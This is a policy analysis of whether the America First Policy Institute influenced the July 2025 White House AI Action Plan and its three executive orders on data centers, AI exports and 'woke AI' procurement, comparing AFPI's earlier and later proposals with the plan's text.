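# The America First Policy Institute and the July 2025 White House AI Action Plan

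## The institute, the plan and the three orders

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) is a nonprofit think tank that former officials of Donald Trump's first administration founded in 2021 to promote his policy agenda. On July 23, 2025, six months into Trump's second term, the White House published "America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan), a set of recommendations for keeping the United States ahead of its rivals in artificial intelligence. The same day, Trump signed three executive orders on data centers, exports of American AI, and political bias in the AI systems that the government buys. Executive orders bind federal agencies but cannot create statutes.

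Several of AFPI's founders and senior staff had by then joined Trump's cabinet, and in November 2025 AFPI published its own AI agenda, which shares a good deal with the plan. Whether AFPI shaped the plan, however, depends on what it had proposed before July 2025 and on who helped write the plan.

### The institute

Linda McMahon, Larry Kudlow and Brooke Rollins launched AFPI on April 13, 2021, less than three months after Trump left office. McMahon, who had run the Small Business Administration under Trump, chaired the board. Kudlow, his former economic adviser, was vice chair, and Rollins, who had headed his Domestic Policy Council, became president and chief executive. According to Axios' *Trump alumni launch largest post-administration group* (2021), planning began in December 2020, and the group opened with 35 people and a first-year budget of $20 million, which Rollins hoped to double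 in 2022. Two senior Trump alumni told Axios that it was by far the largest pro-Trump organization apart from Trump's own operation in Florida.

The purpose of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) was to keep Trump's program alive while he was out of power. Rollins (2021), in *McMahon, Kudlow, Rollins Launch America First Policy Institute*, promised research and policy recommendations "to advance the America First agenda". AFPI is a 501(c)(3) organization, a tax-exempt charity that may not campaign for candidates. A sister group, America First Works, does the political work. AFPI started with 20 policy areas, many of them led by former officials. Former energy secretary Rick Perry led energy, while retired general Keith Kellogg and John Ratcliffe, the last director of national intelligence in Trump's first term, shared national security. AI was not among the areas Axios described.

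Between Trump's two terms, AFPI wrote policy papers and hired people from his first administration. Axios' *America First Policy Institute's "100-year plan" for Trumpism* says it became "something of an administration in waiting". In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that AFPI employees had worked on an unpublished AI executive order for a possible second term (the 2024 draft order). After Trump won, Rollins became agriculture secretary and McMahon education secretary, and AFPI began to recast itself as an outside policy shop for a movement now in government.

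### From Executive Order 14179 to the Action Plan

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Three days later, on January 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, the Trump administration's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. He also gave them 180 days to submit what became the Action Plan.

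The new policy was a single sentence committing the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Nearly all the content was still to be decided, so the people drafting the plan, and anyone who could reach them, had a lot of room to shape it. Trump gave the job to three White House officials: the assistant for science and technology, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser. They were to coordinate with the president's economic and domestic policy assistants, the budget director and any agency heads they thought relevant. The order gave no role to any outside organization.

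The formal way for outsiders, including AFPI, to contribute to the plan was through a request for information, in which a federal agency asks the public for written comments before it makes policy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, opened one in February 2025. The White House's *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) asked academics, companies, industry groups and state, local and tribal governments, among others, which actions the plan should include. Comments closed on March 15, and in April the White House published more than 10,000 of them.

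That number can be misleading. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found that only about 755 of the comments came from organizations. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of whom were worried about AI companies training their models on copyrighted work. Trump spoke about copyright when he announced the Action Plan, but the plan itself contains nothing on the subject, so the largest group of commenters had no visible effect on the text.

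Organizations got more of what they asked for. Many had requested AI training for workers, more data centers, a stronger power grid, and closer work between government and industry, and the plan includes all of these. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, traced other recommendations in the plan to prominent respondents. These include support for open models (which anyone can download and modify), faster permits, tighter security at laboratories and data centers, and research into how AI models work inside. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in government, called the public's input "essential" in *America’s AI Action Plan*, an essay he published in Hyperdimensional on the day the plan was launched. He gave at least as much credit to the federal agencies that commented on drafts.

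The parts of the plan that the comments do not explain are more relevant to the question of AFPI's influence. IAPP found that few organizations had made "woke AI" a priority, yet the administration put it near the top. The plan also went further than the commenters on chip manufacturing, the military's use of AI and export controls, which restrict the sale of listed goods and technology, such as advanced chips, to certain countries. IAPP attributed these differences mainly to the administration's own priorities. An allied think tank could have helped shape those priorities, but on bias at least, officials needed no prompting by the summer, because Trump had already called for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" in the January order.

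The 180 days ran out on July 22, and the White House published the plan the next day.

### What the plan contains

Three men signed the Action Plan, each in a post that Trump had named in January: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, the special advisor for AI and crypto; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who signed as national security adviser. They are the official authors, though they did not necessarily write every line. OSTP led the work, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing with Kratsios. Ball described months of research and writing across the federal government. He did not mention AFPI, but he named no other outside group either, so the omission is weak evidence that AFPI was not involved.

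The authors arranged their recommendations under three headings, which they called pillars:

- "Accelerate AI Innovation" is the longest. It covers the removal of regulations, open models, retraining for workers, scientific research, and the use of AI by civilian agencies and the military. The passages on ideological bias are here too.
- "Build American AI Infrastructure" deals with permits for data centers and chip factories, the power grid, the skilled trades needed for construction, and cybersecurity.
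- "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" joins two aims that pull against each other to some degree, selling American AI to friendly countries and keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. It ends with tests of AI models for national security risks and with safeguards against engineered pathogens.

The plan lists 103 recommendations, though published counts differ. The White House (2025) press release gave "over 90 Federal policy actions", a figure many news reports repeated. The law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025) gives "over 100". *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of what agencies had done by the Wilson Center, a think tank, gives 103. The plan does not number its recommendations, but the full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database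 of AI laws and policies, confirms the Wilson Center's count. It has 58 bullet points under the repeated heading "Recommended Policy Actions" in the first pillar, 29 in the second and 16 in the third. The last one, on national security evaluations of AI, repeats an earlier one word for word, so there are 102 different recommendations. "Over 90" is a loose description of the same list, not a sign that recommendations were later added.

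The bullets also vary greatly in weight. One is for the Justice Department to file comments on rules about deepfake evidence, and another is to stabilize the whole electric grid "as much as possible". Counting how many match AFPI's positions would therefore mean little without considering what each one proposes.

The plan's title also varies, though each version refers to the same plan. The cover of the White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" above the name. The press release of the same day used "Winning the AI Race", which was also the name of the launch event, according to My Central Oregon's *Trump administration’s new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025). Writers who worked from the document use the shorter form, and those who worked from the press release use the longer one. The House Science Committee's staff used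 both on a single page.

### What a plan can do and what an order can do

The Action Plan has no legal force. It gives its objective as to "articulate policy recommendations", and IAPP classed it as an advisory document with no direct authority over what the government does. The press release went further and presented the items as steps that the administration "will take in the coming weeks and months", but that was a political promise, and an agency that ignored a recommendation would have broken no rule. The plan was also limited, as Ball explained, to what agencies could do with their existing funding and legal powers, so it contained few requests to Congress.

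An executive order is an instruction that agencies must carry out, within the limits of the president's powers. The closing clauses of Executive Order 14179 set out the usual limits. Agencies must act consistently with existing law and within the money Congress has appropriated, and nobody outside government gains a right to enforce the order in court.

Trump's three orders of July 23 turned selected parts of the plan into instructions to federal agencies. "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" (Executive Order 14318, the data center order) directed agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and their power supply, and to offer qualifying projects financial support and federal land. "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" (Executive Order 14320, the exports order) directed the Commerce Department to set up a program to help American companies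 sell chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad as complete packages. "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (Executive Order 14319, the woke AI order) directed agency heads to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if they meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

One of the plan's 103 recommendations is a Commerce Department program to gather export proposals from groups of companies. The exports order adds a responsible official, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and a 90-day deadline, as CSET noted.

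Backing from an order seems to have helped, though it has not guaranteed results. The Wilson Center found that by August 27, 2026, the export program had drawn 78 applications, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named any priority package. The data center order had opened a fast-track permit process to data center projects, and a first project had entered it. The auditors judged seven of the 103 recommendations complete, meaning that agencies had produced the public output. They judged 54 partly carried out and nine in progress, and found no public evidence either way for the other 33.

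A president cannot override state law merely by issuing a plan or signing an order. Federal preemption of state law requires a statute or a regulation based on one. The AI Action Plan instead recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funds. In December 2025 Trump went further with Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and tied that process to federal grants. The administration still needed Congress to enact a national standard that would displace some of those laws, and it asked Congress to do so in March 2026.

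Agencies had to act on the orders, whereas the plan only gave advice. If AFPI could show that it was behind an order that matches one of its proposals, that would therefore be a larger achievement than influencing a line in the plan.

### Which AFPI texts came first

AFPI published its first full statement of AI policy, *America First AI Agenda* (America First Policy Institute, 2025) (the AFPI agenda), on November 24, 2025, four months after the plan. The agenda cites both the exports order and the woke AI order by number, and praises the latter. AFPI introduced it as the start of its "emerging technology portfolio". On the same day, the America First Policy Institute (2025) announced an accompanying three-year, $10 million initiative and described the agenda as "in alignment with the work already begun by the Trump Administration". It called the initiative "Winning the AI Race", the phrase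 the White House had used in July.

Where the agenda and the plan agree, AFPI may have been following the White House, or it may have been writing down views that its staff had held for years and had passed on to friends in government. The agenda is not enough to establish which explanation is right, and only material from before July 23, 2025 can count as evidence for the second.

| Date | Event | AFPI text, and its place relative to the plan |
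|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The Washington Post reports on the 2024 draft order | Before: an unpublished draft on which AFPI employees reportedly worked |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 and sets the 180-day deadline | |
| February 2025 | OSTP invites public comments | |
| March 15, 2025 | The comment period closes | |
| April 2025 | The White House publishes more than 10,000 comments | |
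| July 23, 2025 | The White House publishes the Action Plan; Trump signs the three orders | |
| November 24, 2025 | AFPI announces its $10 million initiative | After: the AFPI agenda |

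## What AFPI proposed before July 2025

The 2024 draft order is the only AI proposal from before July 2025 with a reported link to AFPI. AFPI disowned it, and its more unusual ideas are not in the Action Plan. Under its own name, AFPI published proposals on energy, defense, China, regulation and social media. Some of these resemble parts of the plan, but AFPI did not present them as AI policy.

### The 2024 draft order

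In July 2024, The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) described an executive order that Trump's allies were drafting for a second term. The newspaper had seen a copy, but the text has never become public, so only a few provisions and phrases are known. The order would have launched a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology and an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations". "Industry-led" agencies would have evaluated AI models and secured AI systems against foreign adversaries. One section was titled "Make America First in AI".

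The link to AFPI rests on one anonymous source, whom the Post described only as a person familiar with the matter. The source said AFPI employees had been involved in the effort, which could mean anything from writing the order to commenting on it. AFPI's spokeswoman, Hilton Beckham, said the document did not represent the organization's "official position" and was an example of the thousands of policy ideas AFPI received each month. In the remarks the Post printed, she neither confirmed nor denied that her colleagues had worked on it. The Trump campaign pointed to an earlier statement that no policy was official unless it came from Trump or his authorized staff.

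The anonymous account is plausible, because AFPI was openly drafting orders for a future president. AFPI's *The America First Transition Project Introduction* describes a team that had been working since June 2022 and had begun more than 50 draft executive orders, with another 100 in development. Raw Story's *MAGA think tank's Trump transition plan goes 'further' than Project 2025* cites a New York Times report that AFPI had nearly 300 ready. Beckham's answer is also plausible, because an organization with that many drafts will have some that its leaders never adopt.

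After the election, Trump's team worked from lists of draft orders supplied by AFPI and two other conservative groups, according to a Reuters report carried by Firstpost. An AI draft could have reached the White House that way. If it did, it had little visible effect on the first AI order of the new term, Executive Order 14179, which did not call for Manhattan Projects or industry-led agencies.

### How the draft compares with the plan

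| Element of the 2024 draft order | Nearest part of the Action Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" | Two reviews of federal rules that hinder AI | Match |
| "Manhattan Projects" for military technology | Wider use of AI in the Defense Department, but no crash program | Partial match |
| "Industry-led" agencies to evaluate models | Evaluations led by a government body | Difference |
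| "Industry-led" agencies to secure AI systems | Security work led by government, with companies as partners | Partial match |
| "Make America First in AI" (a section title) | The goal of "global dominance" in AI | Match, on the goal only |

The closest match is on regulation. In the plan's introduction, the White House called for the country to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers", which is close to the draft's wording. The plan recommended two reviews. OSTP was to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hold AI back, and it issued that request in September 2025, according to the Wilson Center. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, was to work with all of them to revise or repeal any rules, guidance or other documents that unnecessarily hinder AI.

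The recommendation on state AI rules and discretionary funds, under the same heading, goes beyond anything the Post described, and so do two others. One calls for the Federal Communications Commission to examine whether state AI rules interfere with its duties. The other calls for officials to review the investigations the Federal Trade Commission opened under Biden, along with its past orders, and to seek changes to orders that "unduly burden AI innovation".

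The match on regulation is not evidence of AFPI's influence, because the Republican Party had publicly made a similar promise. Its 2024 platform pledged to repeal Biden's "dangerous" AI order and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The platform's language is also closer to the later documents than anything known from the draft. The phrase "human flourishing" appears in both the January order and the introduction to the plan, and the plan has a section on free speech. OMB's review follows from a general deregulation order that Trump had signed on January 31, 2025, so his officials had enough reason to review AI rules without a draft from AFPI.

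On defense, the draft and the plan share a priority but not a method. The original Manhattan Project was a concentrated program to build one new weapon. The plan's five recommendations on AI in the Defense Department are mostly about putting existing technology to use:

- train military and civilian staff in AI
- set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems
- list routine work that AI could take over, and automate it
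- sign agreements that give the military priority access to computing power in a national emergency
- turn the Senior Military Colleges into centers of AI research and teaching

The authors also recommended high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. They proposed a program under the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, to make AI systems easier to understand, control and protect from attack. This program is the closest thing in the plan to a military technology project, but it is not a weapons program.

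The comparison with the Manhattan Project returned in November 2025, when Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a program to train AI models on federal scientific data. Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI 'Genesis Mission'* that the White House likened the program to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". One of its stated goals is stronger national security, but the Energy Department runs it, and the program's six priority fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, are scientific and industrial. Hendrix also noted that the program resembles an Energy Department initiative from the Biden years. The shared comparison is therefore poor evidence that the 2024 draft survived.

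The draft and the plan differ most sharply over who should test AI models. The draft would have assigned testing to new agencies led by industry, while the plan assigns it to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. According to the full text in AGORA, CAISI was to lead evaluations of the most advanced models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It was also to check foreign models for hidden vulnerabilities, and Chinese ones for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

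Under the plan, CAISI was to test American models "in partnership with frontier AI developers", but the plan does not require developers to submit models. This is lighter than Biden's approach, which used emergency powers to require safety testing. Still, the plan has the government run the body that judges companies' products, whereas an industry-led agency would have let the companies run it.

CAISI has since done the work that the draft would have given to industry. In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced that CAISI had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. The Wilson Center found that CAISI had also published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of a third, Kimi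 K3, with its British counterpart.

The two documents match more closely on security, since both included protection from foreign adversaries and gave companies a role. The plan, however, put the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies in charge of helping developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders. The Department of Homeland Security was also to set up a center to share information about AI threats with the operators of critical infrastructure.

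The remaining match, on American leadership in AI, is too general to be useful evidence. "America First" is Trump's slogan as well as part of AFPI's name, and a section's title is not enough to determine what the section contained.

Even where the draft and the plan agree, the ideas may have come from people outside AFPI. The Post linked the friendlier position on AI to technology investors who were moving toward Trump. One of them, David Sacks, who later signed the plan, had hosted a fundraiser for Trump at his home and was about to speak at the Republican convention. The Post also reported that the Heritage Foundation was drafting its own AI policies to encourage research and limit China's access to the technology.

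### What AFPI published under its own name

Web searches found no AFPI paper devoted to AI from before July 2025. AFPI staff may have written opinion articles on the subject, but the institute's main policy documents covered other topics. AFPI unveiled its *America First Agenda* in July 2022 at a summit where Trump gave the keynote speech. The agenda has ten headings, from the economy and healthcare to elections and the border, and does not mention AI.

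Of AFPI's earlier proposals, its energy chapter, *Make America Energy Independent*, is the closest to the Action Plan. AFPI complained that, before reforms in Trump's first term, federal environmental impact statements averaged more than 600 pages and agencies took four and a half years on a single project. It named six laws that might need modernizing. Four of them appear in the plan's section on permits: the National Environmental Policy Act, the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and the Superfund law on cleaning up toxic sites. The two documents also overlap on electricity. AFPI warned that closing coal plants made the grid less reliable, and it wanted regulators to put a value on "dispatchable" power, which operators can turn on when they need it. The plan recommends stopping power plants from closing too early and connecting dispatchable sources as quickly as possible.

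The proposals are similar, and AFPI's came three years earlier. But AFPI was arguing about household energy bills, pipelines, and oil and gas production, whereas the plan focuses on power for data centers. AFPI considered new legislation the most effective remedy, while the plan relies mostly on changes agencies can make themselves, such as exempting more data center projects from detailed environmental review. Most importantly, AFPI asked the government to "reinstitute" permitting reforms from Trump's first term. Officials who had served in that term, or admired its record, could have arrived at the same policy without reading AFPI's chapter.

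AFPI's *Fight Government Corruption by Draining the Swamp* described federal regulation as a hidden tax on business. It objected in particular to guidance documents, which are informal agency statements that do not go through the legal procedure for making rules. The plan's OMB review of AI rules also covers guidance documents, which is a more specific match than a shared dislike of regulation. However, the plan ties that review to Trump's January 2025 deregulation order, which was not specifically about AI.

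AFPI, however, wanted more regulation of large technology companies, some of it by states. *Restore America's Historic Commitment to Freedom, Equality, and Self-Governance*, another chapter of its 2022 program, accused them of silencing opinions they disliked. *Rein in Big Tech and Protect Kids Online*, an AFPI brochure of uncertain date, proposed that Congress make the major social media platforms carry all lawful content, as telephone companies must, if they want to keep their legal immunity for what users post. It also called on states to pass similar laws. The July 2025 plan called for less regulation of AI and proposed limiting funds for states whose rules got in the way, though it added that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. AFPI could hold both positions because social media and AI are different products, but its record on Big Tech gave no reason to expect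 the plan's approach to AI regulation.

AFPI's defense proposals have more in common with the 2024 draft than with the plan. In *Deliver Peace Through Strength and American Leadership*, AFPI criticized the "quasi-monopoly" of a few large contractors and wanted the Pentagon to hear from start-ups as well. It also proposed moving money from a fund for overseas operations into new weapons and technology, "particularly satellites and hypersonic weapons". That would fit the draft's Manhattan Projects, and the Post noted that newer defense companies such as Anduril and Palantir stood to gain from more military spending on AI. The plan contains nothing on hypersonic weapons, and its agreements on emergency computing power would be with cloud providers and other operators of computing infrastructure.

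AFPI also wanted to keep China out of American infrastructure and to end the military's dependence on Chinese drones. The plan similarly recommends keeping adversaries' technology out of the power and telecommunications systems that support AI, and looking for weak points in the supply chain for American drones and robots.

AFPI's China policy otherwise left out export controls on chips, the measure that matters most for AI. *America First China Policy Principles in Practice* (2022) lists tariffs, penalties for the forced transfer of intellectual property, limits on Chinese investment and closer scrutiny of foreign students. It does not mention AI or chip export controls, even though the Biden administration had imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips two months earlier. The AI Action Plan includes tighter enforcement of those controls and new ones on parts for chipmaking machines, neither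 of which can be traced to this paper.

In May 2024, two months before the Post's report, AFPI's publishing arm brought out *An America First Approach to U.S. National Security*, a book of essays by Fleitz, Kellogg and colleagues (2024). The press release, *AFPI Releases New Book*, promotes chapters on Ukraine, Israel, China, the military and the border. Neither the release nor AFPI's *An America First Approach to U.S. National Security Key Excerpts* mentions AI, though individual chapters may touch on it.

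Mike Waltz, who wrote a chapter of the book while he was a Florida congressman, became Trump's national security adviser in January 2025. In that post he shared responsibility for producing the plan, but he left in May, before it was finished. Writing the chapter did not make him a representative of AFPI, and nothing in the book's publicity suggests that he and AFPI had worked on AI together.

Searches found no comment from AFPI in response to the government's request for information in early 2025. AFPI may still have sent one, because the file kept by NITRD, the federal office that helped OSTP collect the comments, leaves out duplicates and responses that officials considered off topic. Two of AFPI's founders were also in the cabinet by then and could speak directly to the officials writing the plan, but no record has emerged of their doing so on AFPI's behalf.

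## The three orders compared with AFPI's positions

AFPI supports the aims of all three orders and has asked the government to go further in each area. It wants one permit to replace all other federal permits for major projects, a global ban on selling China the machines that make advanced chips, and public disclosure of the values that companies build into AI models. AFPI published these proposals in November 2025, four months after Trump signed the orders.

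### Data centers

In the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, the data center order, Trump offered large projects faster permits, financial support and federal land. A data center comes under the order if it needs more than 100 megawatts of new electricity supply for AI work, roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes. The order also covers what data centers depend on, such as power plants, transmission lines and chips, and the factories that make these things. To qualify for help, a project must meet one of four conditions:

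- its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending
- it adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load
- it protects national security
- the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it

Data centers don't need to meet the $500 million threshold. The order covers only those that exceed 100 megawatts, which automatically meet the second condition. The threshold is more useful to suppliers, because a turbine factory or a transmission line can cost a great deal and still use little power.

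Much of the order concerns environmental review. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), agencies must study the likely effects of a "major federal action", which can include granting a permit or lending money. Categorical exclusions let them skip the detailed study for kinds of work that normally do little harm. Trump gave agencies 10 days to list existing exclusions that could help data centers, and told the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, to coordinate new ones. He also told agencies to presume that aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not give the government substantial control over it. A developer could then accept a federal loan below that limit without triggering a review, though a federal permit might still require one.

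The Environmental Protection Agency was also to loosen or rewrite rules on air, water and toxic waste that affect these projects. Officials were to hold one consultation on endangered species to cover ten years of common construction work, instead of a separate one for each project. Agencies could also nominate projects for FAST-41, a program created in 2015 in which a federal council publishes a timetable for each project's permits and tries to keep agencies to it.

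Under the order, the Interior and Energy departments were to offer sites they control, and the Defense Department was to lease land on military bases through competitive bidding. The Environmental Protection Agency was to find contaminated former industrial sites that developers could reuse.

The America First Policy Institute proposed a much more ambitious change than the permitting order, but in much less detail. Its November 2025 agenda calls for a "Gold Permit" that "supersedes and replaces all federal permitting requirements" for high-priority infrastructure. Trump could not have created such a permit by executive order, because many of the requirements come from statutes. AFPI did not explain which projects would count as high priority or what a developer would have to prove to get the permit.

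AFPI also addressed household bills, which the order does not mention. It wanted new energy infrastructure "without raising costs on everyday consumers", and proposed incentives, such as faster permits, for developers who supply their own power. The order gives these developers some help, because a power plant that mainly serves a data center can qualify for the fast track. But developers who take all their electricity from the public grid get the same help, so the order gives them no reason to prefer self-supply.

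Two more of AFPI's proposals would ease pressure on the grid. Data centers that agreed to cut their power use during shortages would be connected sooner, and the government would keep an emergency reserve of transformers, gas turbines and other scarce parts. AFPI also called for repealing state laws that delay projects, including those that copy NEPA, but the order leaves those state laws alone.

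AFPI proposed a more gradual program in its 2026 paper *Building Energy Dominance*. It recommended that Congress simplify approvals for routine work, give agencies enforceable deadlines, narrow the lawsuits that can stop a project, and let states take over more federal reviews. Some of its proposals extend the order's methods, such as letting agencies borrow one another's categorical exclusions more freely and making old industrial sites easier to reuse. AFPI praised the administration for "bold action" within the existing system but wrote that "more fundamental reform" was still necessary.

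AFPI has also credited the data center order directly. Yusuf Mahmood, its director of AI and emerging technology policy, testified in April 2026 before a House committee on competition with China. *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) cited the order as evidence that the administration had begun to dismantle the rules causing the shortage of energy for AI.

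Agencies have begun using the order, but it has not yet led to any finished data centers. The Wilson Center found that two projects had entered FAST-41 by August 27, 2026: an expansion in Richmond by the data center company QTS, and the PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio. The Energy Department had chosen four federal sites for its first round, and officials had picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease at one of them, Savannah River in South Carolina. The department had already identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, so the order is not solely responsible for this progress.

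The Wilson Center found no completed data centers, new power supply or measurable cuts in waiting times that it could attribute to the plan. It blamed this more on the difficulty of building infrastructure in America than on the administration, a diagnosis close to AFPI's. Federal regulators had ordered all six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to address the effects of data centers on local communities, a concern closer to AFPI's than anything in the order.

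### Exports

Trump laid out a procedure for selling American AI abroad in the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the exports order. Companies form a consortium and propose a "full-stack" package, meaning one that contains every layer a foreign customer would need:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
- systems for preparing and labeling data
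- AI models
- security measures
- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming

The consortium must also name its target countries, explain who will build, own and operate the data centers, and list the federal help it wants. It gets no exemption from export controls. The commerce secretary chooses the winners after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments and OSTP. Federal agencies can then support the winning packages with loans, loan guarantees, equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

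Under the Action Plan's recommendation for this program, deals must meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". *Promoting the Stack*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, quotes the recommendation in full.

The Commerce Department took more than eight months to invite proposals. Companies could apply from April 1 to June 30, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026). By then, critics doubted that the program would change much. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) urged the administration to use the program as a tool of foreign policy, not merely to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

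In mid-November the department named its first 33 consortia, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. The program's new name follows a later Trump order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in federal documents. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", and the companies will get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Salesforce's package combines its cloud system, Informatica's data management, and AI agents that run on models from Salesforce and other companies.

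The order originally required every proposal to cover the full stack, but a second phase, which opened on November 30, lets companies apply for help with single deals without it. This makes the criticism by Winter-Levy and Tawil harder to answer, since a company seeking help with one deal may well have already planned to make that sale.

AFPI agrees with the order's main aim. Its agenda argues that the best technology is worth little unless people adopt it widely, at home and abroad. AFPI wanted the government to write standards that make American AI easier for businesses to integrate, and to warn allies about the risks of relying on Chinese systems. It also suggested retaliatory trade measures against governments that treat American AI companies unfairly.

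The biggest difference concerns China. AFPI wanted to stop every country from selling China the main machines, and machine parts, used to make advanced logic and memory chips. A global ban would also have to bind foreign suppliers, and some of the most important are Dutch and Japanese. AFPI presented the ban as a way to promote American exports, apparently reasoning that China cannot offer other countries a complete alternative to the American package if it cannot make enough advanced chips. The usual objection is that toolmakers would lose a large market and China would develop its own machines faster. AFPI did not answer that objection in the agenda.

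The exports order contains no new restrictions on China, but the Action Plan does address them, in three recommendations:

- Officials should enforce existing chip controls more strictly, and explore features that reveal where a chip is.
- The Commerce Department should develop new controls on the subsystems of chipmaking machines, since existing rules cover mainly the complete machines.
- The government should press allies to adopt matching controls, and consider tariffs and other penalties if they refuse.

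AFPI and the plan agree that subsystems are a gap in controls and that allies must take part. AFPI asked for an outright ban, while the plan left the scope of new controls open. The law firm Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Releases AI Action Plan and Three Executive Orders* noted that the plan gave no details of forthcoming controls. The plan goes further than AFPI on finished chips, because it discusses enforcement, while AFPI's agenda makes no specific recommendation to restrict their sale to China.

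The government has not adopted AFPI's ban. In August 2026 the Wilson Center found that the administration had not yet made major changes to the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment it inherited from Biden. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to any overseas data center that will rent significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

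The same rule formally rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that the government never enforced. So officials are trying to sell more chips to approved buyers while closing routes to China. Also in November, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement to allow exports of advanced chips worth tens of billions of dollars (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

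In 2026 AFPI talked less about chipmaking machines and more about other ways China might catch up. Mahmood devoted most of his testimony to the theft and sabotage of American AI, especially distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He cited a report by the AI company Anthropic that attackers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. He treated chips mainly as a Chinese weakness, and cited an estimate that all Chinese organizations together owned about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

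Mahmood did not repeat the call for an equipment ban in any of his seven recommendations. He mentioned chip diversion only briefly, as one way China could catch up and as a subject for an official intelligence assessment.

By September, AFPI was more openly worried about chips. It warned in its introduction to an opinion article on Europe's digital policy that "powerful AI chips are moving into China again", and urged the United States and its allies to preserve their lead. It did not specify there whether it meant smuggling or licensed sales. If it meant the latter, it was criticizing the administration's own decisions.

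### Woke AI

The woke AI order, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies to the large language models that federal agencies buy. Agency heads may procure only models that follow two principles:

- Truth-seeking: a model must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
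- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Because of the exception for judgments that users can see, a company can meet that part of the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives a model), its specifications or its test results. Trump told OMB, which had to write the detailed guidance, to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. He also told it to allow for technical limits, leave companies some latitude, and make exceptions for national security systems.

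The penalties are contractual. New contracts must require compliance with the order, and if an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke its terms and failed to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the vendor pays the cost of removing the model. The order does not govern what companies sell to other customers, and under its text the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

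AFPI praised the order in its agenda but wanted similar disclosures made to the public. It proposed that the government "require or incentivize" companies to publish the subjective judgments they build into their models, along with their evaluations and any significant security incidents. AFPI also wanted companies to disclose payments they receive for influencing how a model presents candidates, campaigns or ballot measures.

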